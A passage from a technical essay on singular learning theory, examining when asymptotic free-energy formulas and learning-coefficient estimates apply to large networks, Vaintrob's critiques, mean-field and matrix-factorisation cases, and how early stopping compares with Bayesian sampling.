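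The third condition limits every curvature to 30 at the Pythia-6.9B settings, so the theorem may not cover the experiments it is meant to explain. But the condition is stricter than the argument needs, because $M$ ignores the sign of the curvature. If the step size is small enough for the steepest direction, positive curvature pulls two chains together, as the tether does, and only negative curvature drives them apart. A proof that limited only the negative curvatures, to a size below 30, would allow the small ResNet's curvature of $+150$, though a checkpoint in the middle of training could still violate that limit.

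The other conditions are also demanding. Chen and Murfet suggest that $Q = 10$ is reasonable. If we take $M = 15$, the bound becomes $6.7A + 20B$, so guaranteeing agreement to within 1 requires something like $A = 0.1$ and $B = 0.015$. Together, the dropped modes must then change the loss by no more than 0.015 anywhere the chains go. Chen and Murfet also regard the need for large minibatches as a weakness, since SGLD is meant to work with small ones.

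Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the estimator can't distinguish the two distributions, not that the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss on the effective distribution. If the checkpoint is such a minimum, the gradient of that loss is zero there, and the gradient of the true loss has a norm below $A$. By the formula for a linear slope, the slope error is then at most $t^2A^2/\gamma$, or $A^2/3$ at these settings. The explanation by modes and the explanation by slopes therefore both require the remaining gradient to be small.

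The modes suggest why the gradient might be small while the network still has much to learn. A network without capacity for more rare word pairs gets no useful gradient towards learning them, and one that has not yet learned a coarse distinction may get little gradient towards the finer distinctions within it. These are plausibility arguments, and they apply best when training has slowed. They don't cover a network that is learning quickly, such as the MNIST networks in their first few epochs. Chen and Murfet say they "do not completely resolve" why estimates work away from minima, and claim only that a checkpoint is more likely to be a minimum of the effective loss than of the true loss.

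The bound does explain why the estimate includes weaker modes as $t$ rises. Since $t$ multiplies the whole bound, $A$ and $B$ have to shrink to compensate. Consider a word pair that accounts for one in 100,000 pairs in the text. If the network lost what it had learned about this pair and assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 possible next words, the average loss would rise by about $10^{-4}$. At $t = 10$, this would add 0.001 to the estimate. The pair would begin to matter only at a $t$ of around 10,000.

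One could test this directly by estimating the same network's coefficient on ordinary text and on text drawn from the effective distribution. The two estimates should agree at small $t$ and differ once $t is large enough for the missing modes to matter. Chen and Murfet give many examples of modes but don't report this comparison.

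## Do the asymptotic formulas hold for large networks at realistic sample sizes?

For an exactly Bayesian learner, the free energy formula gives a complexity penalty of $\lambda\log t$ plus smaller terms. In the worked spectrum (10 directions with curvature 1, 100 with $10^{-3}$ and 1,000 with $10^{-6}$, with $\gamma = 1$), the exact penalty is $\frac12\sum_i\log(1+th_i)$, which is 336 at $t = 10^5$. The leading term alone gives about 6,390, which is 19 times the exact value. Adding the constant term, $\frac12\sum_i\log h_i$, gives about $-863$, which is impossible because the penalty starts at zero and can only rise with $t$.

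| $t$ | Exact cost | $\lambda\log t$ | $\lambda\log t$ plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 28 | 2,556 | −4,697 |
| $10^5$ | 336 | 6,390 | −863 |
| $10^7$ | 1,740 | 8,946 | 1,692 |
| $10^9$ | 4,249 | 11,501 | 4,248 |

The formula is accurate to within 3% at ten million examples when the constant is included, but without the constant the error stays above 10% until $t$ is about $10^{62}$.

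### How large the remainder can be

Watanabe's theorem puts no limit on the size of the bounded remainder, and it doesn't describe how the bound changes with the number of parameters. For a quadratic loss with every curvature positive, the leading term and the constant combine into

$$F(t) \approx \lambda\log\frac{t}{t_c},$$

where $t_c$ is the geometric mean of the ratios $\gamma/h_i$. For the worked spectrum $t_c$ is about 474,000, and below that value the formula gives a negative cost.

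The number of parameters $d$ matters here only through its effect on $t_c$. If a larger network has the same distribution of curvatures, $t_c$ doesn't change. If the curvatures follow the power law $h_i = i^{-2}$, $t_c$ is about $(d/e)^2$, or $1.4\times10^{11}$ for a million parameters. If each curvature is $e^{-c}$ times the previous one, as in the sloppy models of systems biology, $t_c$ is about $e^{cd/2}$. The formula needs an amount of data exponential in $d$ only in this last case.

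Comparing the free energies of two solutions is easier than computing either one, because any part of the remainder that they share cancels. The part that doesn't cancel can still decide the comparison. The constant terms gave solution $B$, with a learning coefficient of 505, a higher posterior probability than solution $A$, with a coefficient of 100, up to 24 million examples.

### Small changes to the loss

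Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the theory is correct for any fixed network once $n$ is large enough, but argues that real networks never get there. His argument has three parts:

- The theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow, and real networks have so many parameters that the neglected terms can be enormous.
- The theory's special predictions require the population loss to be exactly singular, and almost any small change to a loss function removes its singularities.
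- In the worst case, the $n$ needed to guarantee the formula is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

He concedes that these points are not strong by themselves, since approximations in other fields often work long before their worst-case guarantees begin.

The loss $u^4$ illustrates the second point, since adding $au^2$ raises its learning coefficient from $1/4$ to $1/2$ for any positive $a$, however small. Small terms of this kind are hard to exclude in a neural network. Vaintrob's examples include a network of sigmoid units that only approximates the polynomial it is meant to compute. The discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory*, an essay that recasts the theory for discrete parameters, includes a related objection that the standard approximation theorems guarantee that two functions have similar values, but not that they have similar singularities.

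At finite $t$, however, a small change has a small effect. Suppose that the true excess loss $K$ and an idealised singular loss $K_{\text{sing}}$ differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere. Then $e^{-tK}$ and $e^{-tK_{\text{sing}}}$ differ by at most a factor $e^{t\delta}$, and so do their integrals, which gives

$$|F(t) - F_{\text{sing}}(t)| \le t\delta.$$

The idealised loss is therefore a safe substitute as long as $t$ is well below $1/\delta$, but its asymptotic formula requires $t$ to be much larger than a threshold $t_s$. A singular model that is not exactly right can still describe learning when $t_s \ll t \ll 1/\delta$, so its usefulness depends on whether this range exists. Vaintrob similarly asks when one can find a singular loss that approximates the true one well enough to predict how the learner behaves.

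In the worked spectrum, treating the thousand sloppiest directions as exactly flat lowers the coefficient from 555 to 55. The formula with its constant then gives 288 at $t = 10^5$, against the exact 336. This works because a factor of 1,000 separates those directions from the rest. The coefficient of the idealised loss is therefore fairly good at this $t$, even though the true limiting coefficient is useless there.

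### Degeneracies that survive

Some exactly flat directions come from the architecture, so changing the data or the target can't remove them. Vaintrob mentions these, using the physicists' term "gauge", but considers them small. Their size depends on the architecture.

- A layer of 1,000 ReLU units with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has about two million weights. Rescaling each unit gives 1,000 flat directions, or 0.05% of the total.
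- In the simplest design of attention head, the loss depends on the query and key weights only through a product of two matrices. With 64-dimensional queries and keys in a model of width 768, this leaves 4,096 of 98,304 directions flat, about 4%.
- If two square matrices enter the loss only through their product, half of all the directions are flat wherever the product is invertible.

In the last case, the correction is as large as everything that remains. But nearly every solution of a given network has these symmetries, so their effects mostly cancel when one compares solutions. The theory's account of simplicity relies on degeneracies that only some solutions have, such as unused units. These degeneracies are usually more fragile than the symmetries. If an unused unit could lower the population loss even slightly, the best solution would use it slightly, and the loss would curve slightly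 along the unit's formerly flat directions.

A ReLU unit whose input is negative on every example is an exception. It outputs zero even after any small enough change to its weights, so its flat directions remain. The degeneracy of ReLU networks is thus more robust than that of the smooth networks that the theorems cover.

### Modular addition with squared loss

Vaintrob thinks the singular description fails outright in two cases. The first is modular addition with squared loss, where he relies on a mean-field analysis. In mean-field theory, a network has so many neurons that each one depends only on the combined output of the others. Under the posterior, the neurons are then independent draws from a single distribution, which depends on the whole network's remaining error.

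His description matches Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their input, and it learns from all $P^2$ pairs of numbers. In a calculation with $P = 401$ and 1,000 hidden neurons, they lower the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which has the same effect as raising $t$. At first every neuron fluctuates around zero. At $\sigma^2 \approx 0.227$ some neurons begin to specialise in the frequencies that solve the task, and below about 0.175 essentially all of them have specialised. Between those values the network's error falls by 30%.

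Vaintrob states the consequence for the free energy without deriving it, but we can see its general form. The free energy is the minimum, over all distributions $q$ of the parameters, of the distance from the prior plus the penalty for loss:

$$F(t) = \min_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi) + t\,\mathbb{E}_q[K]\Big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q$ consists of $N$ independent neurons, each with distribution $p$, and the prior $\varphi$ also treats neurons independently, the first term is $N$ times the divergence of $p$ from the prior for one neuron. This cost is an integral over the neuron distribution, and no singularity determines it.

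The two theories are compatible because they take different limits. If the width $N$ is fixed and $t$ goes to infinity, a term of this kind that settles to a constant is part of Watanabe's bounded remainder, and $\lambda\log t$ eventually exceeds it. If $t$ is fixed and $N$ goes to infinity, the same term dominates. A real network has a particular $N$ and $t$, and neither theorem establishes which limit better approximates it.

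Vaintrob adds that the mean-field term is not a rational number, whereas the theory predicts that $\lambda$ is rational. This argument is weak because $\lambda(t)$ varies continuously with $t$ and needn't be rational at any finite $t$, even in a perfectly singular model.

He also says that experiments confirm the prediction. Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks by Langevin dynamics at each of several scales and found good agreement with their theory, but those networks were learning a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, they solved the theory's equations numerically, after adding an artificial sixth-power weight penalty to separate the frequencies, and they describe the results as consistent with earlier experiments. A term proportional to the number of neurons also seems hard to reconcile with the Melbourne hackathon measurements, which hardly depended on network size. Those measurements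 don't settle the question, because they estimate the slope of the free energy rather than the free energy itself, and they come from ordinary training.

### Taking the width to infinity first

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn the mean-field limit into a general measure of complexity. They define the reduced entropy of a target function as

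$$s(\varepsilon) = \limsup_{N\to\infty}\,-\frac1N\log\pi_N(L\le\varepsilon),$$

where $\pi_N(L\le\varepsilon)$ is the prior probability that a network of width $N$ has loss at most $\varepsilon$. This probability is the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ from the definition of $\lambda$, weighted by the prior. The learning coefficient describes how $V$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero in one network, whereas the reduced entropy describes how it shrinks as the network grows, at one tolerance.

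Their main theorem is about networks of fixed depth learning functions of bit strings. An infinitely wide Bayesian network can learn a family of such functions from polynomially many examples if and only if the reduced entropy is polynomially bounded, which is also the condition for networks of polynomial width to learn it. One direction of the proof selects polynomially many neurons from the infinite network and shows that they still compute nearly the same function on every input. The result explains generalisation in a very wide network without reference to singularities. But because it ignores polynomial factors, it can't determine which of two solutions has the higher posterior probability when their complexities differ by a factor of two.

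*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) studies another limit, in which the network's width grows with its input dimension. It computes the free energy for a learner whose model matches the data-generating process, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that relies on a symmetry assumption.

### Factorising a matrix

Vaintrob's second case is a linear network that learns a fixed matrix as a product of two trainable ones. He uses it as a rough model of LoRA, a method that represents weight matrices in large networks, or updates to them, as products of smaller matrices. The singular values $s_i$ of the fixed matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its principal directions. The theory gives a special value of $\lambda$ when some singular values are exactly zero, but in trained networks none are. Vaintrob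 says most of them roughly follow a power law $s_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

He considers treating every singular value beyond some cutoff as zero, and concludes that the resulting singular model doesn't predict the true free energy for any range of $n$. He says that neither the dropped values nor the kept ones behave as the model requires, and that even the predicted power law is wrong. He doesn't write down the exact formula or the comparison, and admits to "blackboxing a lot of math".

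Part of the claim can be checked on a 1,000 by 1,000 target with $\alpha = 0.4$, where the loss is half the squared distance from the target and the model keeps the first 100 singular values. For the data to resolve the last kept value but not the first dropped one, $t$ must be much larger than $1/s_{100}^2$ and much smaller than $1/s_{101}^2$. These bounds are 39.8 and 40.1, and dimension-dependent factors affect both equally, so no $t$ satisfies both conditions. The dropped values together account for 47% of the target's squared size, so they aren't negligible either.

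The case is weaker support for the claim that the theory applies only with exponentially many examples. With these exponents, the smallest of the thousand singular values is still 6% of the largest. Sampling at inverse temperature $t$ adds noise of about $1/\sqrt t$ to each entry of the product, and the largest singular value of that noise is about $2\sqrt{1000/t}$. This value falls below the smallest singular value of the target when $t$ is about a million. Well above that, a network with 1,000 hidden units should follow the asymptotic formula for a target of full rank, with $\lambda = 500{,}000$. That is half of what the parameter count of two million would give, because of the symmetry between the factors. In this case, the correction that Vaintrob calls small is the whole difference between singular and classical theory.

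### Guarantees at finite sample size

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, observe that Watanabe's results assume a fixed dimension and so don't apply directly to models with more parameters than data. They prove a bound that holds at every sample size. Let the learner sample from the posterior at a small enough fixed $\beta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average excess loss on new data is at most

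$$\frac{2}{(1-\beta c/2)\,\beta n}\Big[F(t') + \log\frac2\delta\Big],\qquad t' = \frac{(1+\beta c/2)\,\beta n}{2},$$

where $c$ measures how much the loss varies between examples and $F$ is the same exact free energy as before. For the worked spectrum at $t' = 10^5$, the number in the brackets would be 336 plus a small term. The guarantee therefore depends on the finite-scale complexity and needs no asymptotics.

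To obtain explicit results, Wang and Yang then replace $F$ by $\lambda\log n$ plus a constant, which brings back the earlier difficulty. One of their applications is matrix completion, where the learner fits a product of two factors to a sample of a matrix's entries. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 10, with factors of inner dimension 100 and 100,000 observed entries, their formula gives $\lambda \approx 53{,}500$, little more than half the classical value of 100,000, and $\lambda\log n$ is about 616,000. Their upper bound on the constant is of order $H^2(d_1+d_2)\log(r d_1d_2)$, where $H$ is the inner dimension, $r$ the rank, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the dimensions of the matrix. Here that is about 320 million, up to an unspecified factor. The true constant may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that the term with $\lambda$ dominates.

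For ReLU networks, a theorem bounds $\lambda$ by half the number of parameters in the smallest network that can compute the target, however large the trained network is. This seems to explain why excess parameters do no harm. The accompanying constant doesn't depend on $n$, but the theorem doesn't give its dependence on width.

Muta and Imaizumi have a related result outside the Bayesian setting. They bound the number of functions needed to approximate, to within $\tau$, all the losses that a network can produce near a global minimum. The bound is $(1+C/(\tau-\rho))^{2\lambda}$ for every $\tau$ above $\rho$, where $C$ and $\rho$ are constants. Here too, $\lambda$ controls the exponent. The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly, but $C$ and $\rho$ may depend on it.

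### The zero function again

Vaintrob's later example, the tanh network with 128 hidden units that learns to output zero, was supposed to show the asymptotic value setting in only at astronomical sample sizes. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that this value is far below Vaintrob's original figure of 64. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact formula for one input and one output with $H$ hidden units:

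$$\lambda = \frac{H + k^2 + k}{4k+2},\qquad k = \lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor.$$

For $H = 128$ the coefficient is 5.65. For large $H$ it is close to $\sqrt H/2$, so even in a very wide network the singularity lowers it far below $H$, which is half the parameter count.

Vaintrob said that the correction doesn't change the fundamental issue, and Watanabe's own argument partly supports him. It bounds $\lambda$ by considering networks whose input weights are all smaller than $n^{-1/(4\sqrt H)}$, and for 128 units this bound is almost exact. With that many units, the threshold on the weights is about $n^{-1/45}$. At a million examples it is 0.74, and a weight drawn from Watanabe's prior falls below it 54% of the time. Confining the weights to within 0.1 of the singularity would take about $10^{45}$ examples. The limiting coefficient is small, but it describes a region that the posterior approaches extremely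 slowly.

This slowness isn't a general feature of wide networks. Gerraty replied with linear networks, including ones with a softmax output, whose coefficient doesn't depend on the width at all, so that the lower bound on the required data doesn't grow with width either. A lower bound can't show that the formula holds early, but the simplest case does. Consider a linear network with one input, one output and $H$ hidden units, which computes $x\sum_h a_hb_h$. Only the sum matters, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the weights have independent standard normal priors and $x$ has variance 1, the sum is roughly normal with variance $H$, which gives

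$$\lambda(t) \approx \frac12\cdot\frac{tH}{tH+1}.$$

With 1,000 hidden units, $\lambda(t)$ is within 1% of its limit at $t = 0.1$, before the first example. Wider networks approach the limit sooner because every added direction is exactly flat. The value $1/2$ also stays the same under any small change in the target. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks behave differently, and his essay had already made an exception for highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic models. The number of parameters alone therefore doesn't determine whether the asymptotic formula applies.

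### Is infinite data the wrong limit?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, raised a more basic objection. Classical learning theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalises in the limit of infinite data. Generalisation is puzzling only when the training data are few relative to the range of functions the model can express, so a theorem about infinite data and a fixed model does not address the puzzling case.

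Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory gives a rate, $\lambda/n$, as well as a limit. The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution, the prior and how parameters map to functions, whereas a classical worst-case guarantee depends only on the class of functions. Foré also granted that deep learning researchers mostly ask other questions, including ones about behaviour at finite sample sizes.

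The rate answers part of Skalse's objection. If a network has ten million parameters and $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the formula predicts an error of 0.01 after a million examples, when there are still ten parameters for every example. But this is an explanation only if the formula holds at a million examples, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. When the formula fails because of sloppy directions, the true error is usually lower than predicted. For the power-law spectrum with a million parameters, $\lambda/n$ at a million examples is 0.5, while the finite-scale value $\lambda(t)/t$ is about 0.0008. In such a model, good generalisation from limited data comes from the directions that the data have not yet resolved, which the asymptotic formula counts in full.

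A reply in the discussion of Skalse's post separates two questions: how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular do. It says that singular learning theory comes close to resolving the first, though several questions remain open, including whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate in practice. A comment on *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* distinguishes the theory's use of the population loss from its step of letting $n$ go to infinity so that $\lambda$ dominates. Only the second is vulnerable to Skalse's objection.

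Defenders of the theory regard whether the asymptotics hold as an empirical question, as it is for most asymptotic expansions in applied mathematics. They point to the toy model of superposition, a very small network in which the free energy formula worked well at fairly low $n$. Vaintrob agrees that the formula works for models of that size, but he puts the limit at perhaps 20 parameters. Experiments could test how far beyond this the formula works, but they would have to compare free energies at several values of $n$, because one can't determine the size of the remainder from a single estimate of $\lambda(t)$.

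Vaintrob accepts that estimates of the local learning coefficient capture something real about a network at a particular scale, and he has used them in his own research. He would prefer to use the physics names for such quantities, such as free energy, heat capacity and susceptibility, because they are well defined whether or not a singularity produces them. He also expects singularities to matter in some places, for example among the few frequencies a network uses for modular addition, where a small number of variables summarises the behaviour of many weights.

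## Which directions does training leave unlearned when it stops early?

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, whose resolution depends on the inverse temperature $t$. Gradient descent has a different limit, the time it has had to move the weights. The effect of time alone is easiest to see without noise and on a quadratic loss. Each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the solution along direction $i$ by $1-\eta h_i$. After a training time $\tau$ (the learning rate times the number of steps), the remaining distance is

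$$w_i(\tau) \approx w_i(0)\,e^{-h_i\tau},$$

as long as $\eta h_i$ is small. If partly learned directions count as fractions, the number of learned directions is

$$N(\tau)=\sum_i\left(1-e^{-h_i\tau}\right).$$

For a thermal sampler, which draws weights from the tethered distribution at inverse temperature $t$, the corresponding count is $2\lambda(t)$, the sum of the fractions $th_i/(th_i+\gamma)$. For very sloppy directions the two fractions agree if $\tau = t/\gamma$. With that matching, the worked spectrum of 1,110 directions gives these counts:

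| $\tau = t/\gamma$ | Learned by gradient descent | Thermal count |
|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| $10^5$ | 205 | 200 |
| $10^6$ | 742 | 610 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the middle row corresponds to a million steps. For any spectrum, $N(\tau)$ is between 1 and 1.30 times the thermal count. The third row is close to the upper limit because a thousand directions are right at the cutoff. Gradient descent also has a sharper cutoff in time. A direction goes from 10% to 90% learned while $\tau$ grows 22-fold, whereas the thermal fraction needs an 81-fold increase in $t$ to make the same change. For the power-law spectrum $h_i = i^{-2}$, gradient descent has learned about $\sqrt{\pi\tau}$ directions, or roughly 1,770 out of a million at $\tau = 10^6$. The thermal count is 11% lower.

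### Stopping early as a penalty on the weights

In linear regression one can turn the stopping time into an explicit penalty. Ridge regression penalises squared weights with some strength $z$, and covers a fraction $h_i/(h_i+z)$ of the way from zero to the unpenalised solution. Gradient descent from zero covers $1-e^{-h_i\tau}$. The two agree if each direction has its own penalty,

$$z_i=\frac{h_i}{e^{h_i\tau}-1}.$$

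Stopping at time $\tau$ acts like a quadratic penalty of about $1/\tau$ on sloppy directions and an exponentially small one on steep directions. Alnur Ali, Zico Kolter and Ryan Tibshirani studied this correspondence in 2019, and Rudoler, Tan and colleagues tested it in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026). They trained a regression with 10 inputs on 1,000 examples, stopped at step 500, and looked for the penalty whose gradient would cancel the remaining gradient of the loss. One run gives only 10 equations for the 55 unknown entries of the penalty matrix, so they combined runs on 10 data sets and recovered the predicted matrix.

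The test confirms the formula but is only a weak check on the cutoff. The inputs were independent with equal variance, so the curvatures should all lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, with no sloppy directions to leave unlearned. Some training techniques evidently do more than move a cutoff. Rudoler and colleagues also tried to describe dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, by a single penalty on squared weights. That penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient, and retraining with it instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance.

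A similar count of directions does not guarantee a similar error on new data. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove a bound for gradient descent that has the same form as the known bound for ridge regression, with $1/\tau$ in place of the ridge penalty. Their effective dimension counts directions above the cutoff in full, and directions below it by the square of their curvature relative to the cutoff. The cutoff itself is

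$$\frac1\tau+\frac1n\sum_{\text{below cutoff}}h_i,$$

up to constant factors. Longer training lowers only the first term. The second term depends on the amount of data, so a network can leave directions unresolved however long it trains.

Wu and colleagues show that for any ridge penalty, gradient descent can be stopped at a time when its error is at most a constant factor larger than ridge regression's. An earlier result by Ali and colleagues gave the factor as 1.69, but for prediction error it assumed that the true weights have no preferred direction. The factor is 1.69 because gradient descent fits up to 1.30 times as much of each direction as ridge regression does, and the variance from noisy labels grows as the square of that ratio. The error from what gradient descent has not yet learned is always smaller than the corresponding error in ridge regression.

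Gradient descent stopped early can have lower error than ridge regression when most of the signal lies along steep directions. Its error in those directions shrinks exponentially with training time, while ridge regression's shrinks only in proportion to a power of the penalty. In one class of such problems, where the $i$-th direction has curvature $i^{-2}$, the error of gradient descent falls at least as fast as $n^{-8/9}$ with $n$ samples, whereas ridge regression can't do better than $n^{-4/5}$ even with the best penalty.

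*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that explicit regularization with the best penalty can be nearly efficient, but early stopping cannot, even at the best stopping time. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above because the paper compares each method's error with the best possible error, including the constant factor. If the true weights have no preferred direction, ridge regression with the right penalty is optimal, so gradient descent cannot do better.

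Early stopping matters even more in classification, where the training loss may have no minimum at finite weights. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for logistic regression with more parameters than data, the excess loss on new data goes to zero with suitable early stopping and to infinity if training runs to convergence.

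### The same count with different weights

The counts agree because both methods handle sloppy directions poorly, but the methods leave the weights in different states. In an example with $\gamma = 1$ and $t = \tau = 10^5$, gradient descent starts at distance 1 from the solution in every direction.

| Curvature | Typical distance of a thermal sample | Distance left after gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
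| $1$ | 0.003 | practically 0 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.10 | $4\times10^{-44}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Along the sloppiest directions, the two numbers are similar, but the sampler moves back and forth over a range of about 0.95 on either side of the solution, while the stopped run ends at one point, still 90% of its original distance from the solution. Repeating the run from the same start gives the same point. Along an exactly flat direction, the sampler spreads until the tether holds it, and gradient descent doesn't move.

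A sampler spends more time in a region with many sloppy directions because it can explore the region's full volume. A single training run never explores that extra volume, so volume can't explain why it might end up there. The explanation has to be where the run started and how fast it moved.

Starting many runs from random weights restores part of the analogy. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, treat each stopped run as one sample from an approximate posterior. Suppose the initial weights come from the prior, with variance $1/\gamma$ in each direction. Then the variances are

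$$\text{stopped runs: }\frac{e^{-2h_i\tau}}{\gamma},\qquad\text{posterior: }\frac{1}{th_i+\gamma}.$$

If the initial weights have the same spread as the prior, the variance across runs and the posterior variance are both close to $1/\gamma$ in directions well below the cutoff, and they are equal in exactly flat directions. The analogy therefore holds for directions that training has not learned. It fails for learned directions, because the runs all converge to the same value while the posterior keeps a variance of about $1/(th_i)$. Maclaurin and colleagues describe the resulting distribution of runs as filaments that can be orders of magnitude narrower than the true posterior.

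These filaments make the ensemble a poor guide to Bayesian complexity. Maclaurin and colleagues bound the free energy by tracking how much each training step shrinks the volume that the runs occupy. On a quadratic loss, the logarithm of this volume falls by $\tau\sum_i h_i$. For the worked spectrum at $\tau = 10^5$, it falls by about a million, nearly all of it from the ten steepest directions, while the exact Bayesian complexity is 336.

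In experiments by Maclaurin and colleagues, the bound and held-out data gave about the same stopping point for a network with 100 hidden units trained on the Boston housing data. The bound was misleading for networks trained on 50,000 MNIST digits, where it was best at about 30 hidden units, although 300 gave the best test likelihood. They suspect that the bound penalises volume lost early in training along directions that later stop mattering.

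An informal argument extends singular learning theory to early stopping. When training stops before equilibrium, many different functions have nearly the same loss, so the network behaves as if it had additional singularities. Its effective dimension is lower than at convergence, which would explain why early stopping regularises even a model with no exact degeneracy. The quadratic calculation supports the claim about dimension. But these apparent singularities do not by themselves produce the preference for large volumes that the Bayesian theory derives from real ones. That preference also requires an ensemble with the right initial spread, or noise that moves the weights around.

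### Many networks on one path

If training mostly learns steep directions, the predictions of different networks should vary in only a few ways as they train. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues looked for this in 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10 in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023). They varied the architecture, size, optimiser, batch size, regularisation, data augmentation and initial weights, and recorded each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 usable models. They represented each model by its predicted probabilities on the 50,000 training images, as a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions.

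They then projected these points into fewer dimensions while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. By their measure, three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances, and 50 captured 98%. On test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. A smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet gave 84% and 96% on training images. A large ResNet followed nearly the same path as a small one, but faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path.

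The weights, by contrast, did not lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace across different initialisations, and the leading components explained less of the variation as the number of initialisations grew. Stopping training early on a sloppy loss would produce this pattern, because the sloppy weights stay near their random starting values and hardly affect the predictions. Symmetries would also produce it, since networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

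Training can follow a low-dimensional path even without a sloppy spectrum. In a further test on synthetic data, when networks started near uniform predictions, 10 dimensions captured 87% of the structure whether the inputs had a sloppy spectrum or equal variance in every direction. With 10 different starting points, the figure was 85%. Mao and colleagues therefore name the common starting point as a second cause of low-dimensional paths. Networks will follow similar paths if they begin by giving every class the same probability, learn the same easy images first and end near the correct labels.

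*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* later applied this kind of joint analysis to the outputs of transformers trained on different numbers of tasks. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) tries to rebuild small networks trained on modular arithmetic from the main components of each network's path through weight space. Two to six components were enough for 95% of the original accuracy in all 15 conditions, including a model with 2.2 million parameters. Recovering the last few percent can take many small components. Some conditions needed more than 30 to reach 99%, mainly because of one task, adding two squares.

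Low dimension in a single path is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) points out that even a random walk occupies far fewer dimensions than it has steps, because each position is the sum of all earlier moves. In a long random walk through very many dimensions, the first three components carry about 83% of the variance. This effect can't explain why separately trained networks share a path, but a single run needs to be compared with a random walk.

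For linear models, Mao and colleagues worked out in 2025 when such paths are low-dimensional. They assumed that successive curvatures fall by a factor $e^{-c}$, and drew both the true weights and the initial weights at random. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the spread of initial weights contributes strongly to the spread of predictions in only about the first

$$\frac{\ln(2\eta T)}{c}$$

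directions. With $c = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, that is 15 directions after a thousand steps and 29 after a million. It is the same cutoff as in $N(\tau)$, apart from a factor of two that enters because they work with squared distances.

The targets also contribute a few large components, so the dimension of the path depends on the initial weights as well as the spectrum and the training time. Larger initial weights give a higher-dimensional path. When the true weights are at least about nine times as large as the initial ones, fewer than three dimensions cover 95% of the variance for a range of training times and spectra. The dimension of the path can therefore differ from the number of learned directions, although the same curvature cutoff helps determine both.

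### The best time to stop

Leaving sloppy directions unlearned helps only if learning them would increase test error. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) calculates the balance between the benefit and harm of learning them for a linear model with curvatures proportional to $i^{-1-\alpha}$. The paper trains the model with Langevin dynamics on the full data set. This converges to the Bayesian posterior at infinite time and reduces to ordinary gradient descent when the added noise is removed, so a single calculation covers both cutoffs.

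The test error has two main parts. The part due to unlearned directions falls roughly as $\tau^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, because each direction stops contributing once $\tau$ passes the inverse of its curvature. The part due to accumulated noise grows as $\tau^{1/(1+\alpha)}/t$. The best time to stop is when further training adds as much error through noise as it removes through learning, which gives

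$$\tau^*=\frac{\alpha}{2(1+\alpha)}\,t.$$

Kramp and colleagues state that the best stopping time doesn't depend on the number of examples or the number of weights, but they measure time with the gradient summed over examples. With the average loss used here, the best stopping time $\tau^*$ is proportional to the number of examples, as is the inverse temperature $t$. For $\alpha = 1/2$, $\tau^* = t/6$, so when $\gamma$ is of order one, the cutoff set by the best stopping time is close to the thermal cutoff but somewhat coarser.

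In simulations with 100 examples, 100 weights and $\alpha = 1/2$, averaged over 5,000 training sets, the best stopping time was close to the prediction. More weight decay limited the rise in error after that time but hardly changed the time itself or the minimum error. As the noise goes to zero, $t$ goes to infinity and so does the best stopping time. The labels were exact, so the benefit of stopping came from noise in training, but noisy labels would be another reason to stop.

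The theory also predicts a correction to the exponential law when the training set is finite. The sample mixes the directions together, and the slow ones delay learning along the fast ones, so the error falls more slowly than the population curvatures suggest. Counting learned directions by $1-e^{-h_i\tau}$ with population curvatures therefore slightly overestimates how many have been learned, even in a linear model.

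### When curvature changes during training

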